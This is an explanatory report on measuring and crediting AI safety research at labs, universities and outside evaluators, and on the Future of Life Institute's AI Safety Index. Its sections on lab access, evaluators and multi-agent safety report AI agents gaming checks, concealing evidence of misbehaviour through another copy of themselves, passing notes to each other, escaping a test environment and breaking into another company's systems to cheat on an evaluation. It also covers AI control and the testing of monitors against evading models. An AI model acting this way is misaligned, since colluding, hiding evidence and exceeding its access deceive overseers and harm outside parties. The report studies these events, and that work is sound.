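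Strauss and colleagues used the fractional rule for both papers and citations. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half the paper and half its citations. Where possible, they counted an author with several affiliations towards one of the eleven institutions, which slightly favours those eleven.

After the adjustment, the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies had 255, or 37% of the total. But Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any single university.

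By citations, the labs did much better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The figures for all their generative AI papers, on safety or anything else, show how different the two measures can be:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
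| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

OpenAI had more citations than Carnegie Mellon from about one-fourteenth as many papers. Subject matter doesn't fully explain this. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper's odds of being in the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of an academic paper.

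A few famous papers can dominate citation totals. The dataset left out the main version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000, even though OpenAI's safety work would have been the same.

That paper also shows why a citation isn't always evidence of a contribution to safety. It describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models both better behaved and much more useful, and many of the people who cite it probably care mainly about usefulness. Citations also tend to go to the group that made an idea work at scale. Strauss and colleagues note that their count doesn't measure originality, and that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later apply and refine.

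The comparison also leaves out Oxford, Cambridge and Mila, along with every nonprofit and government institute, so the labs' lead holds only against the six universities it includes. The data is getting old, since even the peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers and stops at March 2025.

### Papers about systems in use

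Strauss and colleagues worried mainly that researchers pay too little attention to what happens after a company releases a model. They searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to risky uses and behaviour, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation, copyright and persuasion. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities') matched.

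Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the gap was widest in a few subjects, including misinformation (53 university papers to 8 company papers) and medical settings (53 to 9). Only six company papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Just four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to keep their products safe.

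The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), goes further and says that 96% of companies' safety output stops before deployment. The data doesn't support that, because the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

Strauss and colleagues also report what proportion of the papers in each risk area count as safety work, which allows a better estimate. If those proportions are the same for companies and universities, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12%) deal with these areas, compared with about 82 of the universities' 438 (19%). Both figures are rough because a keyword search will miss some relevant papers and may count a paper twice if it matches two areas. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to look more closely at papers on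 testing and evaluation. The models classified between 15% and 35% of these papers as dealing substantively with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

So the neglect seems real but smaller than the summary suggests, and universities share it. How much it counts against the labs depends on what one thinks safety research is for. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A researcher who expects the worst harm to come from much more capable future systems would reply that studying models before release is the right priority. But even that researcher should probably want to know whether safeguards work in practice, and published papers contain little evidence on this.

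### Who works with whom

The labs look less central when measured by co-authorship, which shows who works together, than by citations, which also capture influence between people who have never worked together. *What holds AI safety together?*, written by social science PhD students, maps the co-authorship links in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Two institutions are linked if their researchers wrote a paper together. The strength of the link is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of possible pairs of researchers, with one from each institution. A ten-author paper with five people from each institution has 25 pairs and a strength of about 3.3, while a split of nine and one has nine pairs and a strength of about 2.3. The students then calculated each institution's eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links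 to other well-connected institutions. Ten papers with leading research groups therefore raise it more than ten papers with groups that nobody else works with.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked highest for centrality and the labs ranked much lower. The students concluded that the labs are surprisingly insular. People who had belonged to more than one institution accounted for many of the connections in the field, and most of them had moved between universities, companies and nonprofits in mid-career. Strauss and colleagues, using a much larger sample, also found surprisingly little joint work between companies and universities.

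The students chose the papers in the corpus by hand, from reading lists and the work of well-known researchers, because they wanted what people in the field regard as the canon. The first readers objected that 200 papers was far too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and thought that adding the papers similar programmes list on their websites would bring the total to 400 or 500. Choosing papers this way also favours famous ones, and labs write a lot of those, so the finding that labs produced the most papers may not hold in a larger collection.

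Fellowships could also distort universities' results. A doctoral fellow who spends a summer with a lab mentor may still put the university's name on the paper, which makes the university look more central than it was. The students accepted this and said they would check how often it happened. It is hard to guess how far correcting for this would move the labs up in the ranking. They could easily be less insular than the map suggests and still rank below Berkeley or Stanford.

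### The count for China

The counts so far mostly cover Western institutions. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, separately counts Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models. Its 2026 report found 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had put the average at nearly 15 a month. Growth from 15 to 57 is too large to be noise, although single months can be unusual, particularly around conference deadlines.

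Universities do most of this work. Concordia identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in 2024, and 20 of them are at universities. As EconoTimes reports, Shanghai AI Lab had co-authors on about one paper in ten. (Despite the name, it isn't one of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.)

The leading Chinese developers, by contrast, publish little about safety. Alibaba has four papers on the index's list, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have none. They also disclose little about their products' test results, as the SemiAnalysis review in China Economic Review showed. As far as anyone can tell from publications, the companies building the models in China don't do most of the safety research there.

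Comparing the 57 papers Concordia counted in one month with Anthropic's 20 on the index's list for all of 2025 would be almost meaningless, because Concordia counts a whole country's research and the 20 are selected papers from one company.

### What share of a lab's research is about safety

These totals favour large organisations, so an assessor may prefer to measure the share of a lab's research that is about safety. Strauss and colleagues found that about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. An average for five companies doesn't show how the leading labs compare with each other or whether any of them is changing.

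Lennart Finke tried to measure how much of three companies' research was about safety, using 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, then rounded each estimate to a yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

The safety share clearly fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke called Anthropic's fall the biggest surprise. He concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. He also concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

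Readers soon found that Finke's program hadn't covered Anthropic's alignment blog, a serious gap because the company puts much of its safety research there. One reader listed more than a dozen missing items, including work on lie detection, on hidden traits that pass from one model to another through training data, and on a joint test exercise with OpenAI. Finke accepted the point and said a second version would be needed. The error affects the trend as well as the level. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to the alignment blog over time, the safety share on its main site would fall even if the company was doing more safety work.

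The Future of Life Institute's list suggests that a lab's count of safety papers and its share can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's safety papers on the list rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Finke found its share falling over the same period. Google DeepMind's papers fell from 13 to 9, while Finke found its share rising. The two sources therefore don't contradict each other, but anyone who looked at only one would get the wrong impression of which lab was publishing more safety research.

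Another objection would remain even if Finke had every public item. Labs publish much of their safety research but withhold most of their work on making leading models more capable, since it would help competitors. One reader argued that the question can't really be answered from public data, because the relevant measure is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and little of that work is public. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research on biology, weather and other sciences, which makes its safety share look small.

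Counting papers can give a badly misleading estimate of how much of a lab's work is about safety. Suppose a lab completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects every year. It publishes all 20 safety projects and 20 of the capabilities projects, so half of its papers are about safety. The next year it becomes more secretive and still publishes all its safety projects but only five capabilities projects. Safety then makes up 80% of its papers, but still 20% of its projects.

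Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If most of the missing papers were about capabilities, secrecy could explain some of the rise that Finke saw.

Finke asked whether successful capabilities work would be published after about six months, which would make a delayed count possible. The reader replied that frontier labs rarely share such research at all. Without a count of the unpublished work, the safety share of a lab's papers reflects its publishing habits more than its priorities. The number of safety papers each year is more reliable, if it covers everywhere the lab publishes and the definition of a safety paper stays the same.

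### Whether work labelled safety makes models safer

All these counts depend on a person or a language model deciding, from a title and perhaps an abstract, whether a paper is about safety. Few of the people counting check whether the work did anything for safety that ordinary progress in AI wouldn't have done.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to score models on safety. It compared dozens of models' scores on these benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training, so a developer could raise its scores on them simply by training a stronger model. The title is the paper's term for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

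The proposed remedy was to define safety research as a set of goals that researchers can measure separately from general improvement in models. This would exclude a fair amount of work that now counts as safety research. A paper that reports a better score on a benchmark of truthful answers might qualify under a loose definition, but it contributes little to safety if the next model would have got the same score without the paper's method.

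A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents, and its users benefit whatever the reason. That is a reason to care about the result, but not to credit a safety team with it. The criticism applies much less to some kinds of research. A model doesn't become easier to interpret just because it is more capable, and a stronger model could well be harder to control. Interpretability is the largest subject among the conference safety papers, with 657, so the objection probably doesn't apply to a good part of the total.

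A year later, Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project similarly complained that companies' research concentrates on what makes their products more usable. This work can still be useful for safety, but the commercial motive suggests that a company would have done some of it anyway.

The 2026 conference classification partly deals with the labelling problem. It has separate classes for truthfulness and general capabilities, and scores each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it. Counting only the high-scoring papers would remove some of the marginal ones. However, the model is given only the title and abstract, which authors often write with reviewers and funders in mind. An assessor with a few days could read 30 randomly chosen papers from each organisation in full and judge whether a more capable model would have made each result unnecessary.

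## What frontier labs can do that outsiders cannot, and what they leave undone

Two safety papers can take the same amount of work, even though one would be much harder to replace. Dozens of groups could test a public chatbot for flattery, but only its developer could measure how the flattery grew during training. Counting papers or staff gives both studies equal weight.

Outsiders are better placed than the labs to do some safety work. A company's own staff are badly placed to announce that it may have crossed one of its danger thresholds, and an outside report of this could be harder to replace than most of what the labs publish.

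### What only a lab has

Labs can run experiments on unreleased models that would make little sense on finished ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment on an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a copy of the model saved partway through its training. An AI agent devised further training to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, and with only about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored close to the released model on those ten. Published recipes for open-weight models use between a hundred and a thousand times as much data at this stage. Outsiders can pay to use the finished Opus 4.8, but they couldn't repeat the experiment on it because Anthropic has already trained it to behave well.

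Labs can also watch a model change during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the preferences of the grader that scored their answers over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. Anyone can test a finished model for this behaviour, but finding out when it develops requires checkpoints from throughout the run.

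Labs also have the advantage of records showing how their models are used. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents found while monitoring the company's own internal use. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR knew about these attempts only because OpenAI chose to disclose them. Labs also have records of their customers' conversations, which could help fill the gap in published research on systems in use.

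Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see whether a malicious user could make them help with biological or cyber attacks. This took a lot of computing power, and according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and expertise for such experiments. The company therefore asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the work, and changed the final experiment in response.

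Only a lab can change its own product. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Outside researchers can show that this kind of training is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to do it.

This access counts as a contribution only when a lab uses it, so a company gets no credit for usage records it never studies.

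### AI agents as safety researchers

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues, from August 2026, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

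A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Its total score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 5% on the other would score 20%, while an ordinary average would give 42.5%. If a method made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its total score was zero. An agent therefore could not score well by fixing one narrow problem and ignoring the rest.

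For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favored the agents. The humans had one attempt and couldn't try again after seeing a score. On three of the seven problems, none of their ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck will have raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They also excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which they found cheating.

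Even so, the result makes headcount a much weaker measure of safety work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and a researcher at $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips for training, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents would work 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time, but a staff count would not include the agents. For this kind of research, an organisation's computing budget is probably a better guide to how much it can do than its payroll.

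People still had to choose the problems and the benchmarks, and a program could score the answers. Much of alignment research can't be scored that way. No benchmark can yet show whether a very capable model is concealing what it knows, for example, and an agent could easily produce a convincing wrong answer that nobody catches. Headcount remains more useful for research that depends on human judgement.

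The labs' advantage here is also smaller than it may seem. Apart from the test on the early checkpoint, the experiments used open-weight models and a version of Claude that anyone can pay for, and the code is public. The $960 is less than the $1,000 credit that Anthropic usually gives outside researchers. A university group could run a study like this one, though a lab could run hundreds at once and use a stronger, unreleased model.

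### What outsiders do better

An outsider can publish a conclusion that a company would rather not hear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's staff may have discussed the same possibility, but readers would have had no way of knowing.

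Outsiders are also more credible than labs when they compare companies. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup. If Anthropic had published that about an OpenAI model, many readers would have suspected a commercial motive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which these companies would be unlikely to show each other.

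Open-weight models give outsiders a third way to do important work, because outsiders can alter these models as well as query them. In a 2024 experiment on unlearning, Li and colleagues disrupted a model's internal representations of dangerous concepts. Its scores on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to chance, while its scores on general tests fell only slightly. Researchers can do this without a lab's permission. But open-weight models are usually less capable than the best private ones, so a method that works on them may fail on the best private ones.

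### Ideas that labs took from outside

AI control, which Redwood Research developed, is probably the clearest case. A count of the three leading labs' safety papers through July 2024 found none on the subject. Two years later, Redwood and METR spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to a summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this. OpenAI would presumably have monitored its agents anyway, so Redwood deserves credit mainly for working out how to test a monitor against a model that is trying to evade it.

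Labs have also adopted outsiders' measurements. METR's time-horizon test estimates the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI used it as one of the outside evaluations of GPT-5, along with a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining many benchmarks. METR in turn used Anthropic's version to assess the company, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

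These cases are easy to trace because the labs adopted the ideas. Outsiders have surely produced other good ideas that no lab has tried, and a list of successes can't show how many.

### What the labs were expected to neglect

In *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to identify subjects that companies would leave to others. They divided work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse into 11 approaches. They then looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by checking the companies' websites and searching preprint titles for safety terms. A preprint counted only if its first author worked at one of the three companies. The researchers assigned each paper to the approach it fitted best.

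| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| AI control | 0 |

The first two categories contain 50 of the 80 papers. The count missed some work. One reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research thought about half of it was absent, but the researchers declined to add papers for one company because that would have made the comparison inconsistent. They also acknowledged that some relevant DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems didn't meet their criteria.

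Because companies keep some research private, the researchers also asked what each company stood to gain from each approach. They considered its reputation, present or future regulation, and whether the work would make products more useful. On that basis they expected three areas to progress slowly without outside support:

- Model organisms of misalignment offer a company little of commercial value. By deliberately building a deceptive model, it could also alarm the public, invite regulation and create evidence for a negligence case.
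- Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, such as collusion or a failure to cooperate.
- Safety by design looks for ways to build AI that would allow stronger guarantees than present methods, perhaps including mathematical proofs. It is unlikely to improve current products, and the resulting systems might be less capable.

The prediction about model organisms has held up badly, at least for Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had separate teams try to discover it.

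The incentives around multi-agent safety have changed too. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months before some of them broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A company with that problem has a practical reason to study it, regardless of any benefit to its reputation. Google DeepMind is also helping to fund outside research on multi-agent risks.

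Safety by design still looks like the area that labs are most likely to leave to others, because it could mean replacing the methods their products depend on. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into one version of it. AI control was not among the three areas, although the mapping found no papers on it. Labs did take it up, so a lack of papers in 2024 was a poor guide to what they would do next.

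### Who pays evaluators, and what they depend on

Third-party evaluators combine some of a lab's access with some of an outsider's independence. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, with direct payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

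Evaluators who refuse payment still need the companies to invite them back, which is the larger problem. METR is unusually frank about this. It let each company leave the Frontier Risk Report project silently at any stage, and it challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report doesn't show which company is safest, even though METR had better access to all four than almost anyone else.

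Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report from September, notes many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a different complaint, that some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety. This complaint is about the evaluators' own views, which they would hold even if the labs had no power over them.

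### When evaluators test, and what they can see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. They sometimes get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and may have to share a single connection with a usage cap. OpenAI says it has given evaluators earlier checkpoints since GPT-4.

Tests run late in development miss some of the most serious problems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.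 The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an evaluator can't learn by sending questions to the finished model.

This is the argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out their terms in some detail. They differ a good deal from those of an ordinary evaluation before release:

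| Assessment | Time and staff | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Not embedded | Final model, a version without guard rails, and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 FTEs for 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
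| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, at least one of them internal only | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's role is somewhat different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It could still make models safer, but it will probably give the public less independent scrutiny.

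### The labs' reasons for limiting access

The labs' main reason is confidentiality. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a leaked training method could help a less careful company catch up. OpenAI adds that some evaluations need models that will answer any request, however harmful, and that these require strict security. Its principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help attackers.

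METR accepts that companies may reasonably check reports for trade secrets, and says that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Other critics say the restrictions go well beyond what confidentiality requires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two groups seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before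 any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a serious concern. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The better agreements at least let readers see where the limits are. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that refusal.

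METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which is one of the most useful figures an assessor could have. Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny. Confidentiality explains this decision less well, because Anthropic already had the right to redact the result and could have let METR see the number while keeping it private.

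### Crediting joint work

Much of the best safety research now needs both a lab and an outsider, so an assessor needs a way to divide the credit. The assessor can record separately who had the idea, who provided access, who did the work and who used the results.

| Project | Idea | Access | Work | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's agent monitor | Redwood Research | OpenAI | Redwood Research and METR | OpenAI |
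| Retraining test of gpt-oss | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside reviewers | OpenAI |
| Automated alignment researchers | Chen and colleagues, building on earlier proposals | Anthropic, and the makers of the open-weight models | An Anthropic fellow, a Berkeley researcher, an Anthropic researcher and Claude agents | Anthropic, in a trial on one checkpoint |

To judge where an idea came from, the assessor should find the earliest publication and check whether other groups were close to the same result. To judge whether the idea was used, the assessor needs evidence that it changed something. OpenAI provided some evidence of this kind for gpt-oss by recording which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explaining why it had rejected the others.

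Access is the hardest contribution to assign credit for. The monitor test couldn't have happened without OpenAI, but only because OpenAI controls who may examine its systems. Similarly, a car manufacturer that lets an inspector into its factory has done something useful, but few people would say it had done half the inspection.

A single figure depends on the weights chosen, so it helps to try more than one set. For the monitor test, equal weights for all four roles give OpenAI 50% of the credit, Redwood Research 37.5% and METR 12.5%, if the two outside groups share the work equally. With no weight on access and equal weights on the rest, Redwood gets 50%, OpenAI 33% and METR 17%. When the order changes like this, it is better to report the four answers without a total.

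## Using the scorecards that rank AI developers

A scorecard gives each company a single grade, which is convenient for anyone who can't spend weeks collecting evidence. Readers can often undo some of the judgements behind the grade and check whether the ranking changes.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine developers, which the institute chose mainly for the capability of their models. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. They arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains:

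- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report weaknesses.
- Current harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, the handling of serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how a company's published policy identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers.
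- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers published specifications of how models should behave, incident reporting, voluntary schemes and positions on regulation.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew about. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on legal structure. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

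The six domains count equally, although they contain different numbers of indicators. Published safety research is one of four indicators in existential safety. If the reviewers weighted those four equally, research would make up about 4% of the overall score. The index is therefore mainly evidence of how carefully companies build and release models, and very weak evidence of who produces the most safety research.

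### The grades

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
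| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company can come first with a C+, as Anthropic did. The table supports the claim that the three leading labs follow better practices than the other six developers, but not the claim that those practices are good enough.

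Existential safety has the lowest marks. The reviewers found that even the top three labs had no explicit strategy. They placed these labs ahead of the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Some of the low marks seem to come from disagreement about what research is worth doing. One reviewer criticised the labs' reliance on interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A researcher who thinks interpretability is the best approach would presumably have given Anthropic more than a D+.

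How high the grades are also depends on who is grading. One panel member, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the index. More lenient reviewers might have given every company higher grades, but the ranking would probably have changed much less.

Small changes in grade between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and the report's text gives it a C+ in one place. This edition also has one new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

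### Changing the weights

A reader can check how much Anthropic's lead depends on the choice of domains by converting the letter grades back into numbers. A B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's average is (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6, or 2.55. OpenAI's is (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) ÷ 6, or 2.10, so Anthropic leads by 0.45.

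A reader who cares about testing, safeguards and plans for dangerous models may think that the governance and information-sharing domains provide too little evidence about any of these. That reader could drop both domains and use the remaining four.

| Company | Published score | Recomputed, six domains | Recomputed, four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
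| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.93 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks to about 0.28, but the ranking stays the same. A good part of the lead therefore came from Anthropic's governance and openness.

The recomputed scores are too low for all nine companies because they are based on rounded letter grades. The institute apparently rounds down when it turns a score into a letter, since Anthropic's 2.66 received a C+ although it is closer to a B-. Even if restoring the lost fractions helped OpenAI as much as the published totals allow, OpenAI and Anthropic would be roughly level in the four-domain version.

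The top four companies stay in the same order under almost any choice of weights, because each company's letter grade is at least as high as the next company's in every domain. The exception would be a version based almost entirely on risk assessment, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ but the institute says OpenAI leads. The order is much less stable lower down. The published scores put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba by 0.01, but in the six-domain recomputation Alibaba leads with 0.68 to Z.ai's 0.57.

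### Silence and other limits of the index

The index relies on what companies publish and what they tell the institute. The institute can't check most of this information and has to assume that official reports are true. Some important practices leave almost no public evidence. For example, the institute couldn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on that protection.

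On a scorecard, a company that says nothing about a practice looks much like one that doesn't follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer and took the bottom four. Perhaps careless companies are less likely to fill in safety surveys, but not answering also lowers a company's score, because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, it would be worth about 0.07 of a point overall, which is enough to separate Z.ai from Alibaba but far too little to lift Alibaba to Meta's level.

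Missing answers probably matter more because they leave reviewers with less to grade. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind could still earn some credit for related policies or for details they supplied in the survey. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies.

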